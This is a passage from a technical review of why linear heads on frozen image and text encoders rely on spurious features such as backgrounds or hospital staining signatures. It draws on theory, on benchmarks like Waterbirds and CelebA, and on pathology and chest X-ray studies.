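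This calculation ignores chance similarities between the noise of different cases and is too crude for the experiment, which had about 100 exceptions. In a more careful version, Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin head depends more on the spurious feature than on the core one if the exceptions are few enough, the features numerous enough and the scale of the spurious feature large enough. This can happen even with fewer features than training cases.

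### Early stopping and the statistical skew

A head can also rely on the ground because training stopped too soon, which is the statistical skew. At the start of training all the scores are zero, so every case has the same influence on the first step. If the ground has scale B and agrees with the label in a fraction p of cases, that step changes the shape and ground weights in the ratio 1 to (2p − 1)B. With p = 0.95 and B = 3, the ratio is 1 to 2.7. A head with weights in that ratio mislabels every cow on sand.

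Later steps correct this, but slowly, because the loss becomes flatter as the scores grow. When B = 1, gradient descent has a simple exact solution for the exponential loss, which behaves much like log loss. After training time t, the scores of a cow are

on grass: ln(1 + 2pt),

on sand: ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The ratio of the ground's weight to the shape's weight is the difference between these scores divided by their sum. For p = 0.95, it starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.37 at t = 100, 0.18 at t = 10,000 and 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds for a wider class of tasks. The ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, and it shrinks more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger.

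To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, they built a dataset in which each image appeared once with a spurious feature that agreed with its label and once with one that disagreed. They then copied the agreeing images until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Copies do not change the max-margin head, because they add no new points. Yet networks trained on the dataset with copies were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On the simple tasks they analysed, linear heads did not rely on the spurious feature if neither skew was present.

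### Features that are easy to read

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, how well it predicts the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it. They generated data with two features and varied the predictivity and scale of each. They compared each model with the best possible classifier, so that sensible use of a second informative feature did not count as bias. A sufficiently available feature could dominate a deep network's decisions even when the other feature predicted the label better.

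This bias was small in linear models and increased with depth and with nonlinear layers. The table for the ridge example shows the same result at λ = 0, where the head ignores the ground despite its larger scale. Scale does affect a linear head when there is a penalty, when training stops early or when several heads fit the data equally well.

The encoder is a deep nonlinear network, so its training may favour available features before a user adds a head. In one test, Hermann and colleagues trained an image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. The network relied too much on the larger object, even when it was less predictive. They suggest this may be why networks often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of an image than the object does.

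Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found a further cause, the variation within each group of images. They considered a linear model trained with squared error on groups whose average feature vectors are perpendicular. If a group makes up a share π of the data, its average vector has length m, and the average variance within groups is v, then the size of the weight along that group's direction is

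πm/(v + πm²).

In an example with m = 1, cows on grass make up 45% of the data and cows on sand make up 5%. If v, the variation within groups, is 0.5, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09. If v is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.98. Variation within groups therefore has the same effect as a ridge penalty, and it reduces the weight of the small group most.

Lim and colleagues conclude that pursuing large margins is not the only cause of reliance on spurious features, because the imbalance can remain when training penalises large margins. Puli and colleagues had proposed such penalties as a remedy and proved that a head with exactly the same margin on every training case uses only the core feature, provided there are more cases than features. The two results are compatible. In the data of Puli and colleagues, the core feature equals the label exactly, so equal margins are possible. When the core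 feature varies within each group, a linear head generally can't achieve equal margins.

### What a second group of features costs

Extra features can increase the error even without a penalty or a difference in scale, because the head has to estimate more weights from the same data. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates this increase for ordinary linear regression. It considers two groups of p features each. One group generates the label, with added noise of variance σ². In the n training cases, each feature has correlation ρ with its counterpart in the other group, but in the target population the two groups are uncorrelated.

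If the head uses only the group that generates the label, its expected squared error in the target population, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

(σ²/n) Σ d₁ᵗ/d₁ˢ.

If it uses both groups, the error is

σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)) Σ (d₁ᵗ/d₁ˢ + d₂ᵗ/d₂ˢ).

Here d₁ˢ and d₁ᵗ are the variances of the first group in the training and target populations along one of p shared directions, d₂ˢ and d₂ᵗ are those of the second group, and the sums run over the directions. If the variances are the same in both populations, the errors simplify to σ²p/n and 2σ²p/(n(1 − ρ²)). Including the second group therefore multiplies the error by 2/(1 − ρ²), which is 10.5 for ρ = 0.9 and about 100 for ρ = 0.99. The factor is large because highly correlated features rarely vary separately in training, so the data contain little information about how to divide the weight between the groups. Both errors still approach zero as n grows.

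The calculation changes if the user doesn't know which group generates the label. If a head uses only the wrong group, more data does not eliminate its error. Let r be the variance of the noise-free label in the target population. With equal variances, the error from choosing the wrong group is r(1 + ρ²) + σ²p/n. Liu and colleagues proved that using both groups gives the lowest worst-case error once nr exceeds a constant, in this case 2pσ²/(1 − ρ⁴).

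For example, if p = 10, σ² = r = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the constant is 58, so including both groups is safer with more than 58 training cases. With 1,000 cases, the error is 0.01 for the right group alone, 0.11 for both groups and 1.82 for the wrong group alone. A user who knows which features are spurious should drop them, but dropping the wrong group produces far more error than keeping both.

### When labelled examples are very scarce

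With only a few labelled examples, surplus features can reduce accuracy even if the population doesn't change. Luo, Zou and colleagues studied linear heads trained on one to several hundred images per class in *Less is More* (2023). They ranked features by the distance between a feature's averages in two classes, divided by the sum of its standard deviations in those classes. The misleading features have a low ratio, meaning that their values vary widely while the class averages lie close together. With one example per class, two images may differ greatly on such a feature by chance, but the head treats the difference as informative.

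For tasks with five types of aircraft and one training image of each, a head trained on all the features of a ResNet-50 had an error rate of 56.94%. Ranking the features and keeping only the top 5% lowered the error to 50.86%, while keeping about 1% gave roughly the same error as using all of them. But this ranking used the full labelled dataset, which a user with five images doesn't have, and rankings estimated from the few training images did not reliably identify the harmful features. A user also can't choose one small set in advance for every task, because more than 85% of the features were among the ten best for at least one pair of aircraft types.

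An artificial example with two features shows why more data fixes the problem. The class averages are −1 and 1 on the first feature, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and −10 and 10 on the second, with a standard deviation of 10. The second feature is therefore less reliable but has much larger values. Luo and colleagues compared linear heads with a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each case to the class with the closest average.

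| Training examples per class | Classifier | First feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | either (they coincide) | 90.83% | 75.87% |
| 500 | linear head | 95.20% | 97.36% |
| 500 | nearest centroid | 95.21% | 84.37% |

With 500 examples, the linear head can estimate how much each feature varies and weight it accordingly. The second feature then helps, because it carries information about the label. The head's accuracy is close to the theoretical maximum, which is 95.2% with the first feature alone and 97.4% with both. The nearest-centroid classifier ignores the variances, so more examples do not solve its problem. On real images, the harm to linear heads disappeared with a few dozen examples per class.

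Later work has only partly settled how many features a head should use. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (2026) notes that several standard studies of frozen image encoders gave the head the full feature vector without systematically testing whether a smaller one would do better. For language, *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) found that two well-chosen features of the text encoder BERT could match the full set at judging sentiment or grammar. But those encoders were fine-tuned, which can move the relevant information into the chosen features. With a frozen encoder, the user has to find the features that already contain that information.

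## How large are the errors in controlled tests?

Nobody can list a real encoder's core and spurious features in advance, so researchers measure the errors on datasets where they know of one spurious feature and have labelled its value in every case. They then compare the cases where this feature predicts the right answer with those where it predicts the wrong one.

### Three benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs, using the outlines supplied with it, and pasting them onto pictures of open water or forest from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and about 95% of landbirds on forest backgrounds.

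| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 |
| Landbird on water | 184 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 |

In the validation and test sets, half of the birds of each kind appear on each background, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to score reliably.

In two other common benchmarks, the correlation was already in the data. CelebA consists of face photographs. The label is whether the person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender, as the dataset's annotators recorded it. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the label is whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who produced the data tended to use words such as "never" and "nothing" in contradictions. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs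 have a second sentence that contains such a word and follows from the first.

Researchers report average accuracy as well as worst-group accuracy. For Waterbirds, the average weights each group by its share of the training set, because the test set has different proportions. Networks that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned in the ordinary way averaged 94.8% on CelebA, but their worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. On MultiNLI, the average was 82.5% and the worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

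The same experiments are consistent with two mechanisms from the previous section, penalties on large weights and early stopping. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3% when the team made the penalty 10,000 times as strong and lowered the learning rate, and to 6.7% when they stopped training after one pass through the data. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. But they trained the whole network, so changes in the encoder may have contributed.

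### Are these covariate shifts?

The step from training to test in these benchmarks changes how common each group is. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, call this a group-prior shift and point out that it is not a general covariate shift. Whether P(Y|X) stays the same depends on how clearly the input shows the label. By Bayes' rule,

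P(y|x) ∝ Σ P(y,a) P(x|y,a),

where the sum runs over the values a of the spurious feature. If only one label could have produced the input x, that label has probability 1 whatever the group shares P(y,a) are. Otherwise, the shares matter.

Suppose a picture shows a forest and a bird so blurred that it looks as much like a waterbird as a landbird. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds on land backgrounds, so the probability that the bird is a waterbird is 1.6%. If each kind were split evenly between land and water backgrounds, and waterbirds were as common overall as before, the probability would be 23%. The background is therefore a legitimate clue for such a picture in training, and a head is wrong to use it only after the population changes.

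Waterbirds is close to pure covariate shift as long as the birds are recognisable, because the species determines the label. All four groups also occur in training. CelebA is less clear, because hair colour is a matter of degree and the annotators had to choose a cutoff. MultiNLI probably departs furthest from pure covariate shift. Sagawa and colleagues discarded sentence pairs on which the annotators reached no consensus, which suggests that the sentences do not always determine the label.

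### Retraining only the head

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether such errors come from the encoder or from the head. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on the biased training set, froze the encoder and replaced the head with a new linear one. They trained the new head on a balanced part of the validation set, which contained every case from the smallest group and the same number from each other group. They repeated the head training on ten random selections of this kind and averaged the weights.

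The table compares the two heads on the three benchmarks and on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions groups such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Original head, worst group | Original head, average | New head, worst group | New head, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 98.1% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 95.3% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
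| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 82.8% | 74.7% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 92.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |

Since both heads receive the same features, the encoder must have kept enough information to classify most of the birds the original head got wrong. On Waterbirds, the new head removed 18 of the 25 percentage points of worst-group error. The other 7 points could come from information the encoder lost or from remaining flaws in the new head. The new heads have lower average accuracy because the average weights groups by their training proportions, under which the spurious feature helps predict the label.

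The balanced images are too few for the new head to have learned to recognise birds from them alone. The validation set has only 1,199 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and when Kirichenko and colleagues trained the whole network from scratch on balanced validation images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. They also trained the new head on a balanced part of the original training set. Worst-group accuracy was then 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, so most of the gain came from the balance and a smaller part from using images the encoder had not seen.

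They also removed the rare groups from the encoder's fine-tuning data. Every waterbird was then on water and every landbird on land, so the background alone was sufficient and minimal for those data. The original head had 31.9% accuracy in the worst group, but a new head trained on balanced data reached 89.9%. The encoder still contained information about the birds even though the fine-tuning task did not require it. Pretraining on ImageNet was essential for this dataset. When the team trained the encoder from scratch on the usual Waterbirds data, a new head raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%.

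Even the original head gave the bird some weight. In a related experiment, a network's accuracy was 73.8% in the worst group and 93.7% when the same birds were shown against plain grey. For a network trained without the rare groups, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The linear head w₁c + w₂b in the two-feature example adds its inputs in the same way, so a strong background can outweigh a correctly recognised animal.

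Networks do not always rely more on backgrounds than on other features. When the task was to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, similar to that for the usual task.

In some cases, however, the errors came from the encoder. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The label was the vehicle, and in training each digit always appeared with the same vehicle. A small network trained from scratch on these pictures scored 0% in the worst group. A new head trained on features from a different network, which had learned only the digits, scored 61.4%, not far above guessing, and retraining the first network's head worked about as well. When 1% of the training pictures had the other digit, a new head could identify the vehicle almost as well as if the digit had never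 been there.

Retraining only the head also had a limited effect on the preference for texture over shape. When texture and shape conflict, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet follows the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Retraining the head on images without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### How much core information do different encoders keep?

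Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the worst-group accuracy of a retrained head to measure how well the core feature can be decoded from an encoder. They first compared ordinary training with methods designed to protect rare groups. One such method, group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst-performing group, reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After the team retrained both heads, group DRO scored 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%, so group DRO had mainly produced a better head. Across six datasets, no protective method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once the heads had been retrained.

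A penalty on large weights had different effects on the encoder and the head. On CelebA, training without a penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy with the original head, about five points below the best setting, but the highest with a retrained head. The original-head result seems to contradict the ridge example, where a penalty increased reliance on the ground, but these penalties were mild and applied to the whole network. The much stronger penalties used by Sagawa and colleagues did lower worst-group accuracy.

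The choice of encoder mattered more than the training method. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA. Networks with higher average accuracy generally also had higher worst-group accuracy after their heads were retrained. With the original heads, the relation was much weaker, and many of the Waterbirds networks scored around 20% in the worst group regardless of their average accuracy.

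To find out how much of the core information came from pretraining, the team also trained only a balanced head on frozen encoders that had not been fine-tuned. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group. ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with 22,000 classes, reached 94.0%, and fine-tuning raised this only to 94.3%. Many of the bird species in Waterbirds are among those classes, so the encoder had in effect already learned the task. Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn against using Waterbirds as a main test of how well networks learn features.

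Frozen encoders did worse on other tasks. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.1% accuracy in the worst group from a ResNet-50 without fine-tuning, compared with 88.3% after fine-tuning. Izmailov's team also tested satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, measuring accuracy in the worst region of the world. Their best result was 50.6%, even with fine-tuning and a retrained head.

Fine-tuning did not reliably remove the spurious information. On Waterbirds, the background did not become consistently easier or harder to decode. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode from many of the networks.

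### General-purpose encoders with ordinary heads

People who freeze a general-purpose encoder usually train the head on whatever labelled data they have, even if it is biased. Octadion and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions; DINOv2, the self-supervised predecessor of DINOv3; and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet labels. They also included a ResNet-50 that they trained in the ordinary way.

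They studied prediction sets, which list every label the classifier considers plausible. A threshold determines how long the lists are, and they set it so that about 90% of all lists would contain the true label. The first column of figures in the table shows how well a linear classifier can tell water from land using the features, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table also gives the share of lists in the worst group that contained the true label when the head was trained in the ordinary way, and the worst-group accuracy of a head retrained on balanced data.

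| Frozen encoder | Background readable | Ordinary head: lists with the true label, worst group | Balanced head: worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.945 | 56.4% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 0.976 | 50.9% | 83.8% |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 0.964 | 64.7% | 87.7% |
| DINOv2 | 0.961 | 81.8% | 94.9% |

The background is easy to read from all four encoders, but the harm differs greatly between them. DINOv2 and the ViT are almost equal in the first column, yet the ordinary head did much better in the worst group with DINOv2 than with the ViT. How clearly the features show the bird may matter more than how clearly they show the background, but the encoders differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show this.

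The ranking of encoders also depends on the task. On CelebA, CLIP's best head reached 90.5% worst-group accuracy, while DINOv2's best reached only 84.6%. Across encoders and datasets, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary heads ranged from 20% to 84%.

Part of the harm comes from the scale of the features, as predicted in the previous section. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, froze it and trained ordinary linear heads on its features. Whitening the features before training the heads raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, without any information about the groups. Scaling each feature to the same variance without removing correlations between features lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 points. With BERT features on MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference. They suggest that negation words may not be a large-scale feature there, and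 that a model may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Self-supervised encoders may learn spurious features even though they are trained without labels that a background could correlate with. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason. When an encoder learns by matching altered copies of an image, a random crop can cut off the parts of a bird that identify it and still leave plenty of water. The encoder then learns to represent pictures with the same background as similar.

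To estimate how often this happens, the team trained classifiers to tell pairs of groups apart and tested them on altered images. On four datasets, the alterations made it harder to tell apart two classes on the same background than two backgrounds behind the same class. The team also proved, in a simplified model, that a max-margin head can then rely on the background even if all groups are equally common. The team trained its encoders from scratch on the biased benchmark images, so the experiments do not show how strong the effect is in an encoder like DINOv2, which was trained on far more varied data.

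### CLIP and natural backgrounds

CLIP can classify images without a trained head. The user writes a short description of each label, a second network turns the descriptions into vectors, and the classifier picks the label whose vector is most similar to the image's. The user supplies no training data, so such data cannot be the cause if CLIP makes more errors on unusual backgrounds.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports the accuracy of OpenAI's original CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, in each Waterbirds group. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% of those on water.

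Waterbirds pictures are collages, so Wang, Lin and Chen (2024) collected ordinary photographs of animals for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, groups each animal's photographs by whether the background is common or plausible but less common. One CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass. Accuracy fell on the less common backgrounds for CLIP models with different designs and pretraining data, while networks trained on ImageNet labels could be more robust. Larger CLIP models and better pretraining data reduced the drop.

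Later work disputes how much of this drop is due to the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found gaps of more than five percentage points for every CLIP model it examined. But masking the background hardly changed the gap for some models, including two large ones with gaps of about 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to differences in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar animals. A polar bear on grass may also be farther away or in a different pose from one on snow. The Waterbirds collages avoid this problem because the experimenters chose the background independently of the bird's pose, but the collages are less realistic.

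Kirichenko and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 and trained a head on 45,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes. The head misclassified 8% of objects on a black background and 14% on randomly chosen backgrounds. This increase was much smaller than in Waterbirds, where the experimenters had deliberately made the correlation between background and class strong.

Fitting a head can also make CLIP less robust. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted images by how strongly they showed the spurious features of their class. It then tested whether each of 89 models was more accurate on images with weak spurious features than its accuracy on images with strong ones would predict. CLIP lost much of its advantage when a linear head trained on ImageNet replaced the text descriptions, although the encoder was the same. *From What to How* (2025) likewise found that CLIP was more robust to spurious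 correlations than linear classifiers, and that larger CLIP models were more robust than smaller ones. But CLIP was worse than the linear classifiers at handling ambiguous words, such as "crane", and writing in the image.

### Have newer encoders narrowed the gap?

The gap between worst-group and average error seems to have shrunk but not disappeared. In tests by Octadion and colleagues, a good encoder with a balanced head had an error rate of about 5% on the worst Waterbirds group, but ordinary heads on the same encoders still did markedly worse on that group than on average.

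There is less evidence for the newest image encoders. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that results for SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images and text, were consistent with those for CLIP in tests on pairs of vehicle types. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues report that a linear head identified plants and animals in a large wildlife collection with 89.8% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for the best encoder trained with text. Both figures are averages and don't measure accuracy in the worst group. The pattern that Izmailov and colleagues found suggests that a head trained on balanced data would do well in the worst group with such an encoder, but it doesn't predict how a head trained on biased data would do.

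The researchers got the text figures in this section by fine-tuning BERT, a model from 2018. These figures are a poor guide to how a head trained on frozen features from a current language model would perform.

### What these tests cannot show

The size of the error depends partly on how strong a correlation the experimenter builds in. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits in five classes, each with its own typical colour. They trained a small network from scratch at each correlation strength and measured its worst-group accuracy on randomly coloured digits.

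| Training digits in their class's typical colour | Original head | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|
| No relation between class and colour | 94.5% | – |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A score on Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird type in 95% of training images, doesn't predict the size of the error in an application with a weaker or stronger correlation.

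The experimenters also know which feature is spurious, and they need to know this to form the groups, compute worst-group accuracy and select balanced data for a new head. A user may not know, for example, that the photographs of one class came from a different camera, and a head that does well on every combination of bird and background could still rely on the camera. The validation data are also unusually favourable. Sagawa and colleagues note that the validation set in a typical application would be as skewed as the training set, which would make it harder to tune a model for the worst group.

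Most of these tests change only how common the groups are, while the cases within each group stay similar. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also changed the make-up of the rare groups. On coloured digits, the accuracy of retrained heads fell substantially. On Waterbirds, where the mix of species within the rare group shifted moderately, most of the methods compared also lost accuracy. A balanced set helps most if its rare cases resemble the ones the classifier will later be used on.

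## What happens when the patients or hospitals change?

Researchers can use medical datasets to test encoders on populations that really differ. These datasets usually record which hospital supplied each image, and often the patient's sex and race, so researchers know some of the redundant information in advance.

It is easy to confuse whether such an attribute is decodable, used or harmful. The attribute is decodable if a head can predict it from the features. A head trained to predict something else, such as a diagnosis, uses the attribute if the head's output depends on it, but the head can also give a decodable attribute no weight. Using the attribute is harmful if it causes errors in a new population, and does no harm where the attribute's relation to the label still holds.

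### How a hospital marks its tissue images

To make a pathology image, a laboratory preserves a piece of tissue, cuts it into thin slices, stains them, usually with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), and scans the slides. Laboratories follow different staining recipes, and scanners differ in optics, resolution, compression and software, so images from different hospitals can look different. In Camelyon, a Dutch collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients, the images from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Nijmegen (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026, *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*).

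A scanned slide is too large for most encoders, so researchers cut it into small square patches. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, grouped Camelyon patches from five hospitals by their features in Phikon-v2, a pathology encoder. The groups agreed with the hospitals at 0.46 and with the presence of tumour at 0.00, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In a plot of the directions in which the features vary most, patches from the three hospitals with the same type of scanner formed a single cloud, while the other two hospitals, which each used a different scanner, formed separate clouds. The scanner therefore seems to affect this encoder's features more than the other differences between laboratories do.

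The signature can be a strong clue to the diagnosis in public data. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection, has slides from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that each TCGA source code stands for one institution and one cancer type, so the code is enough to identify the cancer type.

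### Reading the hospital from the features

Several teams have trained classifiers to predict the hospital from frozen features. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine pathology encoders in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, and de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. The two groups then worked together on PathoROB, a benchmark with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, which they published in June 2026. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, summarises the results for 20 encoders. Grisi and colleagues also tested 20 encoders on some of the same data.

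| Study | Data | Classifier | Accuracy for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kömen and colleagues | Camelyon, 2 hospitals | linear head | almost 100% |
| Kömen and colleagues | TCGA lung cancer, 5 sources | linear head | over 90% for most encoders |
| de Jong and colleagues | TCGA, 5 cancer types, 5 sources | linear head | 93–99% |
| BIFOLD (PathoROB) | average of 3 datasets | linear head | 88–98% |
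| Grisi and colleagues | Camelyon, 2 hospitals | nearest neighbours | 91–100% |

The hospital can clearly be decoded from the encoders' features. In the tests by de Jong and colleagues, it was easier to predict than the type of cancer, for which linear heads on the same features scored 69–83%. Some patches may not show enough tissue to identify the cancer. After adjusting the colours of all the images to a common standard, Kömen and colleagues could still identify the hospital with over 97% accuracy on Camelyon and over 80% on the lung images for most encoders.

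To test whether the signature leads to wrong diagnoses, de Jong and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common label among the patches with the most similar features. When the classifier chose the wrong cancer type, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from. With five sources, 20% of these neighbours would come from the same source as the patch by chance. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. Linear heads tended to fail on the same patches, which suggests that they use the signature too, but doesn't prove it.

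A nearest-neighbour classifier can predict tumour and hospital equally well as long as a patch has neighbours that match it in both. Grisi and colleagues therefore looked at neighbours that match in only one. For each patch, they measured the distance to the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from the other hospital, and to the five nearest with the other diagnosis from the same hospital. The last column of the table gives the share of patches for which those with the other diagnosis were at least as close.

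| Encoder | Accuracy for tumour | Accuracy for hospital | Wrong diagnosis at least as close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 22.5% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well, and the hospital an image came from is easy to predict from either model's embeddings. But the hospital dominates the distances between embeddings in only one of the models. As in the cows and camels example, a feature's scale matters as well as the information it carries.

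The PathoROB team uses a robustness index to measure how diagnosis and hospital compete to determine a patch's near neighbours. The index is the number of near neighbours that share the patch's diagnosis but not its hospital, divided by the number that share exactly one of the two. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and those pretrained on more data tended to score higher.

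### When hospital and diagnosis go together in training

Kömen and colleagues tested directly whether classifiers use information about the hospital and whether doing so does harm. They trained linear heads to recognise tumour patches from the two Camelyon hospitals. Every training set had 15,000 tumour and 15,000 normal patches, and only the share from each hospital varied. In the balanced set, each hospital supplied half of each kind. In the most extreme set, all the tumour patches came from Nijmegen and all the normal ones from Utrecht. Every head was tested on the same patches, with all the tumour patches from Utrecht and all the normal ones from Nijmegen.

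Heads trained on balanced data scored over 90%. Those trained on the extreme set scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were relying on information about the hospital, and this led to errors. Standardising the colours raised accuracy but left it below 50%.

In the extreme version, the training data contain no tumours from Utrecht, so they cannot show whether the tissue or the hospital determines the label. In a milder version, Nijmegen supplied five tumour patches for every normal one and Utrecht the reverse. All four combinations of tissue and hospital occurred thousands of times, yet accuracy still dropped significantly. The scale of the features may explain part of the drop. Kömen and colleagues found that the directions in which the features vary most separate the hospitals well, and in the ridge example a penalty on large weights favoured such directions.

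The experiment also shows that an attribute can be easier to decode from one encoder than from another and still do less harm. Newer encoders such as Virchow and UNI generally carried a stronger hospital signature than older ones, but their heads were somewhat more accurate when the correlation was moderate.

Grisi and colleagues repeated PathoROB's version of this test with 20 encoders. They gradually increased the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training data, and tested the heads on balanced data from the same hospitals and from new ones. Encoders whose distances depended mostly on the diagnosis lost less accuracy. On three datasets, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.88 to 0.93 at the training hospitals and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. The relation is probably weaker at new hospitals because other differences also affect accuracy.

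They ran a similar test with four encoders that represent a whole slide at once. The task was to recognise prostate cancer. The training slides came from a Dutch and a Swedish hospital, and the outside slides came from a Middle Eastern population. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that the heads lost or gained, averaged over all levels of correlation.

| Encoder | Training hospitals | Outside slides |
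|---|---|---|
| MOOZY | −6.5% | +4.8% |
| PRISM | −7.8% | −8.3% |
| TITAN | −18.9% | −12.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | −24.5% | −10.7% |

With Prov-GigaPath, accuracy on the outside slides was only 54.8% even when hospital and diagnosis were unrelated in training, so a correlation between them can't have caused the failure. A test at a new hospital alone would not have ruled out that cause.

The head matters as well as the encoder. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested six frozen patch encoders on four tasks, each with slides from two hospitals. The heads combined the features of all the patches on a slide to predict its label. As the correlation between hospital and label in the training data rose, accuracy on balanced test slides fell in most settings. With CONCH features on Camelyon, accuracy averaged over all levels of correlation was 79% with one type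 of head and 66% with another. This average depends on a head's general ability as well as its robustness, so the hospital signature doesn't account for all of the difference. CONCH and KEEP, the two encoders trained on both images and text, lost little accuracy on breast cancer slides even at strong correlations.

### Sex and race in chest X-rays

In chest X-rays, the best-known redundant information is about the patient. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) starts from Gichoya and colleagues' finding that neural networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which expert radiologists apparently cannot do. Gichoya and colleagues also froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new head to predict race from its features. Because the head succeeded, they concluded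 that such networks risk using race in their diagnoses.

Glocker and colleagues reply that this test cannot show whether the original head uses race, because two heads can combine the same features in different ways. Suppose two features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If disease depends on their sum and race on their difference, a new head can decode race perfectly. But the disease head computes only the sum, which carries no information about the difference.

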